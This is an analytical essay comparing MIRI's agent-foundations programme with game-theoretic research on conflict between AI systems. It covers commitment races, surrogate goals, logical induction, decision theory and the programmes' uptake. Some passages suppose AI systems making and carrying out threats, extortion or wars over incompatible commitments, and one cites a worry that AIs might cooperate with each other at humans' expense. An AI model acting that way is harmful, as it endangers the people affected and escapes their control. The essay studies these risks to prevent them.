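# How far agent-foundations research is a precedent for game-theoretic research on AI conflict

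## The two research programmes and the argument that links them

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study ideal reasoning, decision-making and agency, in the hope of finding results that hold for any advanced AI. Its researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like, and their theory had little visible effect on the systems that companies later built. AI conflict research is a younger branch that studies why advanced AI systems might fail to reach agreements with one another, or might carry out threats, and how people could prevent this. Much of it relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Because this work also concerns machines that do not yet exist, the record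 of agent foundations raises the question of whether it, too, will have little effect on the systems that are built.

### What each programme asks

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the first programme, on MIRI's behalf, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. They thought no amount of testing could justify confidence in such a system without a formal understanding of why it would continue to behave well outside the tests. They therefore asked what problem such a system solves. One question is how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, since the standard mathematical model puts the agent outside its environment and lets the two exchange bits. Another is what an ideal decision procedure would be. The agenda also asks how a reasoner with finite time should assign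 probabilities to mathematical claims it has neither proved nor refuted, and how it can reason reliably about a successor cleverer than itself. The rest of the agenda concerns agents that accept correction from their programmers and agents that learn what people value.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model for this kind of work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No machine can build the whole tree, but the idea lets programmers see what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. The analogy is slightly too favourable to their project, because Shannon started with the known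 rules of chess and general intelligence has no equivalent.

MIRI chose this level of abstraction on purpose. On the web page that presents the agenda, MIRI explained that it worked on basic concepts and theory because little was known about the design of future systems. Soares and Fallenstein likewise looked for problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. The title "Agent Foundations" came later, to help distinguish this agenda from a parallel one on machine-learning systems, according to a July 2016 note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) still listed among the institute's main priorities a conceptual understanding of "embedded agency", meaning reasoners with no crisp boundary between themselves and their surroundings.

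The main statement of the second programme is a research agenda published in January 2020 by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such failures include destructive wars, extortion and the carrying out of threats. Political scientists, economists and biologists have long studied cooperation, but Clifton expected AI to change the problem. An AI system may be able to bind itself more credibly than a person can, rewrite itself or build a successor, and model its opponent in detail, perhaps by reading the opponent's source code.

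The agenda ranges from public policy to the philosophy of decision. Its questions include which distributions of power are safest, when greater transparency between rivals helps and when it hurts, how machines could make credible promises, which bargaining strategies avoid conflict, and how people behave when they bargain with or through machines. Its last part, on the foundations of rational agency, overlaps with MIRI's programme. It covers reasoning under logical uncertainty and decision theory, both of which MIRI also studies, and a footnote there refers readers to MIRI's agenda.

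Clifton also wrote abstractly for much the same reason as MIRI. Since neither the timing nor the nature of transformative AI was clear, the agenda would discuss cooperation failures in "fairly abstract terms" and favour questions that matter under many possible forms of AI. But Clifton hedged this choice by devoting a section to contemporary AI architectures, reasoning that parts of deep learning may survive into transformative systems, and that experiments on today's systems could lay groundwork even if they do not. The introduction also warns that AI systems or their operators may not be well modelled as rational agents. A system trained by something like evolution, for example, could run on heuristics that no utility function captures. The agenda adds that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, and cites the charge that this happened in Cold War strategy.

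### Chicken and the commitment race

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs: for every combination of actions, a number for each player that measures how much that player values the result. In the game of Chicken two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. With Clifton's payoffs, the row driver's first in each cell, the game looks like this:

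| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two cells in which one driver swerves and the other drives on are both equilibria. Mutual swerving is not, because either driver could drive on and get 1 instead of 0. The crash is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. There is a third equilibrium, in which the drivers randomise. If the other driver drives on with probability *q*, swerving yields −*q* on average and driving on yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. The two are equal when *q* is one tenth, so if both drivers drive on one time in ten, neither can do better by changing. They then crash in one game in a hundred on average, and each driver's expected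 payoff is −0.1.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Every other cell in the table is a Pareto improvement on the crash, so both drivers want to avoid crashing, but each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium they will reach, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. If each driver plays his part in the equilibrium he prefers, both drive on and crash.

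If Row pulls out his steering wheel and throws it from the window in plain sight, Column can choose only between −1 and −10, so she swerves and Row gets 1. Row has gained by giving up an option. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later actions that others can believe. The belief matters because Row gains nothing from throwing out the wheel if Column doesn't know he has done it.

Column can reason the same way as Row, so she also has a reason to commit first. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and both lose 10, the worst outcome in the table, even though each driver's step looked sensible. By the calculation above, if both drivers would swerve without any commitment, a driver does better by committing without knowing whether the other has, as long as the chance that the other is doing the same is below one in ten.

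*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) named this situation and applied it to AI. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself first, so both may lock in incompatible demands. An agent counts as first if it binds itself before learning what the other has done, even if the other acted earlier. An agent that thinks for longer may therefore learn of a commitment to which it must adapt. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two formulas for a reasonable split, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet many years later, they go to all-out war over a difference that a short conversation beforehand might have settled.

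Kokotajlo confines the story to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives way to an opponent who has thrown away the steering wheel, because giving way now has better expected consequences. An opponent would have no reason to throw away the wheel against an agent that reliably refused to reward the move. Kokotajlo did not claim to be certain that the problem is large, and opinion remains unsettled. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself, but then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

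In Clifton's version for AI systems, driving on means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets one's demands, and swerving means making no such commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no person can cancel them, so people who want to be believed have a motive to hand the decision to a machine.

Commitments can also help players avoid bad outcomes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as the discarded steering wheel, from conditional ones, which depend on what others do. Conditional commitments are more powerful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate if the other player cooperates can secure mutual cooperation, while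 an unconditional promise cannot. Clifton sketches a similar solution to the commitment race, in which each agent commits to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a specified split of the prize. If both use the same formula for the split, and both expect more from it than from playing Chicken, neither carries out its threat. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle because it fails if the agents use different formulas or even slightly different estimates of the payoffs.

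The agenda's other main remedy is the surrogate goal. An agent that fears threats adopts an extra goal that it does not really value, and makes carrying out threats against that goal slightly less damaging to the threatener than carrying out threats against its real goals. In Clifton's example, a threatener who meets a refusal and carries out the threat against the real goal loses 2, and the target loses 10. If the threat is against the surrogate goal, the threatener loses only 1.9, and the target loses nothing it cares about. A rational threatener therefore targets the surrogate. This works only if the threatener believes that the target will give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as to threats against its real goals, and Clifton lists reasons why that belief might be hard to produce.

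These arguments use payoffs, options and beliefs, and would not change if the players were states or kidnappers. They involve no neural networks, training data or reward signals. Admirers of the theory consider this its great strength, and it is also the reason to compare the theory with agent foundations.

### The argument from the first record to the second

In this report, a theory is architecture-agnostic if its conclusions are supposed to hold regardless of an AI system's internals, including its architecture, training, decision procedure and learned dispositions. A theory's uptake is its use by people who build, train, test or regulate AI systems. The case for pessimism is as follows.

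1. Agent foundations was architecture-agnostic theory.
2. It had little uptake.
3. The theory of bargaining and commitment between AI systems is the same kind of theory.
4. Theories of the same kind tend to fare alike.
5. So the theory of bargaining and commitment between AI systems will probably have little uptake.

This argument is a reconstruction from different sources, and no single author seems to have put it together. Its conclusion is only probable, and it concerns the research's practical use rather than its truth. Every theorem about the game of Chicken could be correct without changing how a company trains its models.

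Premise 1 closely matches the programme's description of itself. Premise 2 is a historical claim, and its truth depends partly on what counts as use. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was riskier.

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from Clifton, who chose an abstract approach for the same reason as MIRI and conceded that the formal tools in the foundational part of his agenda might be of limited use for understanding the AI systems people actually develop, especially black-box machine-learning systems. But his agenda also provides evidence against the premise, because it includes a section on experiments with existing methods. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, thought it difficult, if not impossible, to begin most of the work of aligning real systems before designs for them existed.

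The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. One reason to believe it comes from a reader's comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine safety before the machines existed, held that safety and capability must evolve together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. If the commenter is right, any theory written in advance is in difficulty, including bargaining theory.

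But the premise also depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases considered similar enough to the new one to predict it. Clifton wanted to know how other formal research had influenced, or failed to influence, critical decisions. The examples given were the application of game theory to geopolitics, cryptography to computer security and formal verification to software, but not agent foundations. Comparing the theory of AI bargaining with cryptography, whose mathematics now protects ordinary internet traffic, gives an optimistic forecast of its influence, while comparing it with agent foundations gives a pessimistic one. Neither comparison is of much use without an explanation of why the earlier theory succeeded or failed.

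There are at least five possible explanations for the limited uptake of agent foundations. The theory may have idealised its agents too far, or it may have lacked experiments, contact with researchers elsewhere, time, or a route to the people who build AI. A difference between the two programmes weakens the argument only if it removes whichever of these limited uptake. Clifton cites scholars of international relations where Soares and Fallenstein cite logicians, but this difference matters for uptake only if those scholars bring tests, critics or users with them.

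Defenders of AI conflict research can point to three weightier differences. The first is that game theory is an established academic field, with results and practitioners far outside AI safety. This challenges premise 4, because two equally abstract theories may fare differently if only one has a profession to correct it and bring it to users. The second is that strategic incentives may not depend on an agent's internals. A driver in Chicken faces the same payoffs whether the driver is a human or a program, so a theory of the situation might still hold after a wrong guess about the agent, while a theory of the agent would not. This challenges premise 3, but Clifton's own warning about rational-agent models limits the challenge, since the payoffs do not determine what an agent that relies on a bundle of heuristics will do.

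The remaining difference between the two programmes is the use of experiments, which also counts against premise 3. Researchers can now have learning agents and language models bargain with each other and compare the results with the theory. They can also examine what a theoretical mechanism would require of a real system. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), for instance, objects that some mechanisms for conditional commitment may be impractical because they require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code. Agent-foundations research had few occasions to raise such objections. However, experiments alone do not provide a way for objections and test results to reach the people who train AI systems.

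## What agent-foundations research achieved and what its record can predict

Whether agent foundations failed depends on what counts as success. Such research can produce theorems, give other researchers concepts to use, and change how people build, test or regulate AI systems. The programme produced at least one strong theorem and its concepts spread unevenly, but it had little visible effect on the systems that companies built. The argument from its record concerns only uptake, but to explain why uptake was poor, we need to know what the research produced.

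### Theorems

The most substantial mathematical result came from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which is about how sure a reasoner should be of a mathematical claim it has not had time to check. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such doubt. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing any digits of π.

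Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this impossible standard with one about betting. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, and by day *n* it has established a finite set of sentences, Dₙ. Each day the reasoner gives every sentence φ a probability, Pₙ(φ), which is also the price of a share in φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that reads the day's prices and places orders, with a running time at most polynomial in *n*. On day *n*, the trader's cash and shares have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that is consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, which means that it can gain without bound while risking only a finite amount. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor,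 if no such trader exploits its market.

Two examples show how much this criterion implies. Suppose first that the price of φ swings forever between 40 cents and 60 cents. A trader that repeatedly buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents on each swing and never risks more than 40 cents of its own money. Its winnings grow without limit, so the market fails the criterion. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore settle down. Now suppose that a fast program prints an endless list of theorems, and that the theorem prover takes far longer to confirm each one. A trader could buy every underpriced theorem and wait for the proof. To avoid losing to this trader, the reasoner must learn to price the *n*th theorem near $1 by day *n*, long before the proof arrives.

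The central theorem is that, for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. The 2016 algorithm pools the efficient traders into a single firm, limits what each can lose, and searches each day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and these prices prevent that.

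*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The team designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that the other ten follow. A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided no efficient method predicts the digits. It can also handle paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when the reasoner's own probability for it today is below 80%, so that being confident in the sentence makes it false and doubting it makes it true. The logical inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge on 80%.

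All this holds only in the limit or as *n* grows, with poor bounds on how quickly, so the theorems give no useful guarantee about any particular day. The algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently, and it does not make decisions, even about what to compute next. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hoped that engineers would one day find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate their shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well. Logical induction is a clear success as mathematics, but they offered no method for getting from the ideal algorithm to a working system.

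### Concepts

Functional decision theory, which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is supported by worked cases rather than a comparable theorem. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it has predicted that the agent will take the opaque box alone. An agent following causal decision theory compares the effects of each act and takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what they already contain. An agent following functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also computed, and chooses the output that would have the best results, which is to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the opaque box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,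 while agents who take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

The same reasoning favours refusing a threat if a threatener who foresaw the refusal would not have made the threat. The theory therefore matters to anyone who studies commitment races. But to compare outputs, the agent must suppose that a function returns something other than what it does return. This is mathematically impossible for a fixed function, and there is no generally accepted account of how to reason from such a supposition. Logical induction did not supply one, and Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow from impossibilities.

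"Embedded Agency", which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant began to publish in 2018, sets out problems more than results. It covers the earlier agenda's questions about decisions, world-models and smarter successors, and also asks how an agent can keep its own parts from working against each other. It could therefore succeed only by giving other people a way to think. It has had some success, as researchers in multi-agent learning have taken up the idea of an agent inside its own environment. Others admired the work without adopting its approach. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes the agenda as "highly speculative" because it makes managing risk depend on new breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference. That paper instead uses established notation and engineering techniques.

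Other researchers adopted MIRI's vocabulary more than its methods. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the core of its agenda, as a label for the problem of building an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. The review also lists corrigibility, the problem of making an agent cooperate when people try to correct it. Its use of MIRI's label shows that other researchers recognised the problem, but not that they expected MIRI's mathematics to solve it.

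### Uptake and the end of the team

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give a rough measure of which approaches developers took up. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Thirty-one dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. Two were in "safety by design", the category nearest to agent foundations, which covers intrinsically safe systems, such as those with formal proofs of how they will behave.

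Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on safety in interactions between AI systems, the category nearest to AI conflict research. They did not classify DeepMind's published work on multi-agent interaction in general as safety research. They also expected no great increase in the companies' incentives to work on either topic. The count leaves out unpublished work and anything other than papers, so it would miss engineers using an idea without acknowledging it. Still, it gives no sign that by mid-2024 AI conflict research had found the audience that agent-foundations research lacked.

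The failure MIRI acknowledged in 2020 was in its engineering-heavy research, not in agent foundations. Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013, alongside efforts to get the alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start. Between 2017 and 2020, according to the strategy update MIRI published after Malo Bourgon became chief executive, the main effort went into a new and "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a small scale and did not try to enlarge the team.

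In 2023 MIRI changed strategy again, putting policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had proved more willing to listen than expected. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent-foundations researchers would be "parting ways" with the institute at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Management had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, and decided against both. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a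 little over a month.

The research continued after MIRI stopped supporting it, but its funding was precarious. Demski planned to continue his main programme, on "tiling agents", which preserve certain properties, such as safety, when they rewrite themselves or build successors. He treats this as a question about trust, since an agent cannot predict in detail what a cleverer successor will do. He applied for grants and opened an account for monthly donations from readers. A new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, sought money for several former MIRI researchers but raised only relatively small sums. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning in worlds too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to describe exactly. It hoped for new funding from ARIA, Britain's agency for speculative research.

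### Rival verdicts

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. Daniel Dewey wrote the most careful outside assessment in 2017, long before the team broke up. He ran technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded MIRI. He agreed with MIRI that the existing ideal models of reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that developers who did not understand what they were building might cause a catastrophe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would give them that understanding.

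Dewey looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or fix it, and found none. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a formal model of a perfectly rational learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired them, but he knew of no system that applied it. He also thought that a theory built from desirable axioms might use quite different concepts from the ones that best describe a neural network. He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He cut the figure to 10% because he expected other research, especially on training systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

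Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, MIRI could do more of it with more money, and he respected the people who believed in it. A contributor to *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum thread about his assessment, quoted the further argument that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring, and that a sensible research portfolio covers many assumptions. One can accept this argument for funding the work and still expect the work to fail.

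In reply to Dewey, Soares suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas researchers were already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He considered Bayes, Shannon and Turing better precedents for basic theory. Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning even when no program computes them exactly, and he argued that a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way. This is a fair reply to the charge that ideal theories never help, but it does not show that a theory of logical uncertainty would. Logical induction, published the previous year, had not yet proved useful in that way.

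Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a more general doubt in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". Physicists can define momentum precisely and use it to predict a great deal. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful concept, but biologists have no formula for it that lets them work out what an animal will be like. Ngo suspected that intelligence resembles fitness more than momentum, and that MIRI's research assumed the opposite. Demski replied that his interest in the subject did not depend on there being one true theory of rationality. Ngo's doubt is very damaging to the hope of building an agent directly from the theory, which would require the theory to be as exact as physics. But a much less exact theory could still help someone who only wants to be less confused about what agents are.

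Since 2024, defenders have usually argued that the work is unfinished, not refuted. Nobody has shown that the theorems are false or the questions meaningless. Some defenders also hope that AI systems will soon speed up research, and want the theory to be ready for them to work on. Others point out that MIRI's agenda was only one kind of agent foundations, and that pessimism about it need not extend to newer mathematical approaches. All of this could be true, but it would not change how much the work has been used. Defenders could also call the work unfinished indefinitely, so their argument would be more convincing if they named a result they expected by a certain year.

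### Why so little of it reached real systems

The case for blaming idealisation is strong, at least for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved what a reasoner with unlimited time would eventually believe, but real AI systems have limited time. Idealisation alone doesn't make a model useless. Shannon's ideal chess player was also impossible to build, but programmers knew how to cut its search tree short and still get decent moves. Nobody found an equally good way to cut down a logical inductor while keeping the properties that made it attractive. Dewey raised this risk in 2017, though he said he had gathered no evidence on it.

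The effect of a lack of experiments is harder to assess. Dewey thought that attempts to apply such theory to existing AI systems would be very informative, and more of them might have shown early on which idealisations were harmless. Demski complained in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research goes more slowly because it lacks the feedback loops of public research, though some at MIRI disagreed. But MIRI turned to more practical work in 2017, and by its own leaders' account that failed too. This suggests that practical work is not enough by itself, but the comparison is weak because the new directions were not experiments on the old theory and MIRI kept much of the work private.

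MIRI's isolation only partly explains the poor reception of its work. MIRI stood outside the university system, wrote in its own style and eventually kept its research private by default. But Open Philanthropy had sent five of MIRI's papers on reliable agent design to seven computer-science professors and a graduate student, as well as to its own advisers. Dewey found most of the reviewers' comments on the papers' aims and conclusions thoughtful and accurate. Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive, but overall they left Open Philanthropy with the impression that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research.

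MIRI's isolation did not stop academic researchers from taking up other topics it had promoted, including corrigibility and the specification of human values. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, made value alignment a central theme of his work. Decision theory, however, gives the isolation explanation some support. Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance there, largely because of conversations with a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously, but far fewer philosophers advocated for it than he would have expected. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication.

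MIRI's leaders gave lack of time as their reason for withdrawing support. In late 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on when to expect artificial general intelligence, and the median answer was nine years. That is a short time for a theory that still has no method of approximation. The programme had also received limited attention, since it was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 until the turn of 2017. MIRI (2024) put its spending on all its work in 2019–2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year.

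But other safety research needed less time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs, dates in its modern form from a 2017 paper, four years after MIRI took up agent foundations. By 2022 OpenAI was using it in products to make language models follow instructions.

Companies adopted human feedback partly because it suited the systems they were building and partly because it was profitable. Delaney and colleagues list three motives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. Human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique, also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Logical induction offered companies none of these benefits. A company that wanted to use it would first have had to fund the development of the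 missing approximation, and would not have gained a product from it.

MIRI had no good plan for getting around this. According to Demski, there was always an idea that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher who dissented from parts of the new strategy, wanted the institute to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and to aim its arguments at regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories. The newsletter that announced the team's departure also reports that a separate MIRI team had been commenting on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. So the institute could reach people who write standards, but it had no agent-foundations result to show them.

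Idealisation and the missing route to developers are therefore the best-supported explanations, and each problem made the other worse. Without a method of approximation, developers had nothing to adopt, and researchers had little reason to look for a method that no developer was waiting to use. Isolation and shortage of time probably contributed. The lack of experiments may have mattered mainly because experiments are a good way to find out which idealised assumptions can fail without invalidating a theory. A livelier academic community or a few more years would therefore help AI conflict research less than showing that some result about bargaining holds, even roughly, for systems that companies train, and giving those companies a reason to care.

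### How much one case can predict

Suppose the verdict on uptake is correct and agent foundations counts as a failure. A simple way to estimate how far this should lower expectations for a similar programme is to treat both as draws from a class with an unknown success rate. If a forecaster's prior is equivalent to having seen *a* successes and *b* failures, the expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and one more failure lowers it to *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1).

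Counting agent foundations as a failure barely changes the forecast of someone who already expected few speculative theories to find a practical use. If their prior has the weight of 2 successes in 20 cases, their expected success rate starts at 10%, and one more failure lowers it to 2/21, or about 9.5%. A uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, has the weight of one success and one failure, so a single further failure lowers the expected rate much more, from 1/2 to 1/3. But few people who know the history of science think it equally likely that 10% and 90% of speculative theories find a practical use. Dewey's 10% estimate for agent foundations itself, written while the team was still at work, suggests that a prior near 10% is not unusual.

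Logical induction, functional decision theory and "Embedded Agency" all had little uptake, and together they are stronger evidence than one failure but much weaker evidence than three independent ones. They shared an institute, a style and several authors, so whatever held one back may well have held back the others. Counting them as three separate cases would lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/5 under the uniform prior, and from 10% to 2/23, or 8.7%, under the 10% prior.

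A better objection is that the cases may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two hypotheses, a pessimistic one that theory written before the systems it concerns is never used, and a second that a fifth of it is. The expected rate is again 10%. A failure is certain on the pessimistic hypothesis and 80% likely on the second, so seeing one raises the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis from 50% to 0.5/0.9, about 56%, and lowers the expected rate to 8.9%. If the second hypothesis had instead put the rate at 90%, the same failure would raise the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis to 91% and cut the expected rate from 45% to about 8%. The record should therefore greatly lower the expectations of people who were confident that theory written in advance would be useful, but only slightly lower those of people who already thought it unlikely.

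These calculations all assume that the two programmes belong in one class. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, divided the field differently in 2020, when he scored ten areas of AI research on how much they help to prevent risks comparable to human extinction. He gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 and gave 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting. Multi-agent reinforcement learning has the experiments that agent foundations lacked, so its lower score gives some reason to doubt that experiments by themselves make research more useful for safety.

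Critch called the scores entirely subjective, but he gave reasons for them. He thought companies would mostly use multi-agent learning to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger people. He found the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because these could prevent destructive conflicts. But he thought even these projects might teach machines to cooperate with one another at the expense of humans.

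He first argued that making AI systems safe enough requires a close understanding of what agents are. If an AI system performs some operation a million times, we must be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe to be even 55% sure that none of them causes a disaster. He also rated agent foundations highest of the ten areas for educational value, at 8 against 6 for multi-agent learning, because he considered it the most useful for questioning faulty assumptions. He lowered its helpfulness rating because people could misuse the same understanding of agents, for instance to manipulate the public.

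Critch thought technical research helps most by showing that future demands on AI companies are feasible, so that governments can make them. He therefore gave 8 to interpretability and to accountability in machine learning, and only 1 to work on learning human preferences, which he expected companies to do anyway. One commenter disputed this ranking of the dangers. He or she agreed that companies have strong incentives to make their systems do what users want, but saw more remaining risk there than Critch did and was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope with the rest. A one-point gap between two low scores is weak evidence, especially since the scores depend heavily on who is right about these risks. The scores also measure how helpful research would be, not whether it would be used.

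Critch's definition of agent foundations, which includes game theory, matters more here than his ratings. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, and he took most of his examples of good work from MIRI and two university groups, Vincent Conitzer's at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell. If his definition is right, MIRI's record covers only about half of agent foundations, and some of the rest is the academic game theory that defenders of AI conflict research cite as the difference between the two programmes.

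## What game theory's standing as an academic field does and does not supply

Researchers on AI conflict can build on game theory, which already has agreed definitions, refereed journals, university departments that train people in it, and applications that governments have paid for. MIRI had to supply most of this for itself. If isolation from other researchers explains why developers made so little use of agent foundations, that explanation does not apply to a programme that borrows from a large academic field.

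One benefit of an academic field like game theory is that other people can find a researcher's mistakes. In *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, a 1999 defence of mathematical models of war, Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow admit that a surprising equilibrium they had published with a colleague was a mathematical error. Because the article had stated all its assumptions, the error was beyond dispute, and they promised a correction.

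Idealised models and the lack of a route to developers explain the record of agent-foundations research better than its isolation does. A mature field therefore helps most if it also has ways to apply idealised models to real cases, and people who want the results.

### A bargaining result worked through

In "Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model" (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a problem that had long looked indeterminate. Suppose Ann and Bob can share $100 once they agree how to split it. Ann proposes a split, and Bob accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he proposes a split the next day, and they keep taking turns, with no deadline, until one accepts. A dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today to Ann and 80 cents to Bob, who is less patient.

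Any split can be a Nash equilibrium. Bob might plan to refuse anything under $95, and if Ann takes this plan as given, she can do no better than offer $95. But if she offered $90, Bob would be foolish to refuse, because the most he could get tomorrow is $100, which is worth $80 to him today. Game theorists exclude such bluffs by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still the best one from every point the game could reach.

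Only one answer meets this requirement, as Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in a short proof published in 1984. Let *M* be the most that Ann can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it is her turn to propose. On Bob's turn, Ann will accept anything above 0.9*M*, so Bob can keep at least 100 − 0.9*M*. On Ann's turn, Bob will therefore refuse anything below 0.8 × (100 − 0.9*M*), which leaves Ann at most 20 + 0.72*M*. So *M* is at most 20 + 0.72*M*, and hence at most 20/0.28, or $71.43. The same argument shows that the least Ann can get is no smaller than $71.43. Ann therefore offers Bob $28.57, and he accepts at once.

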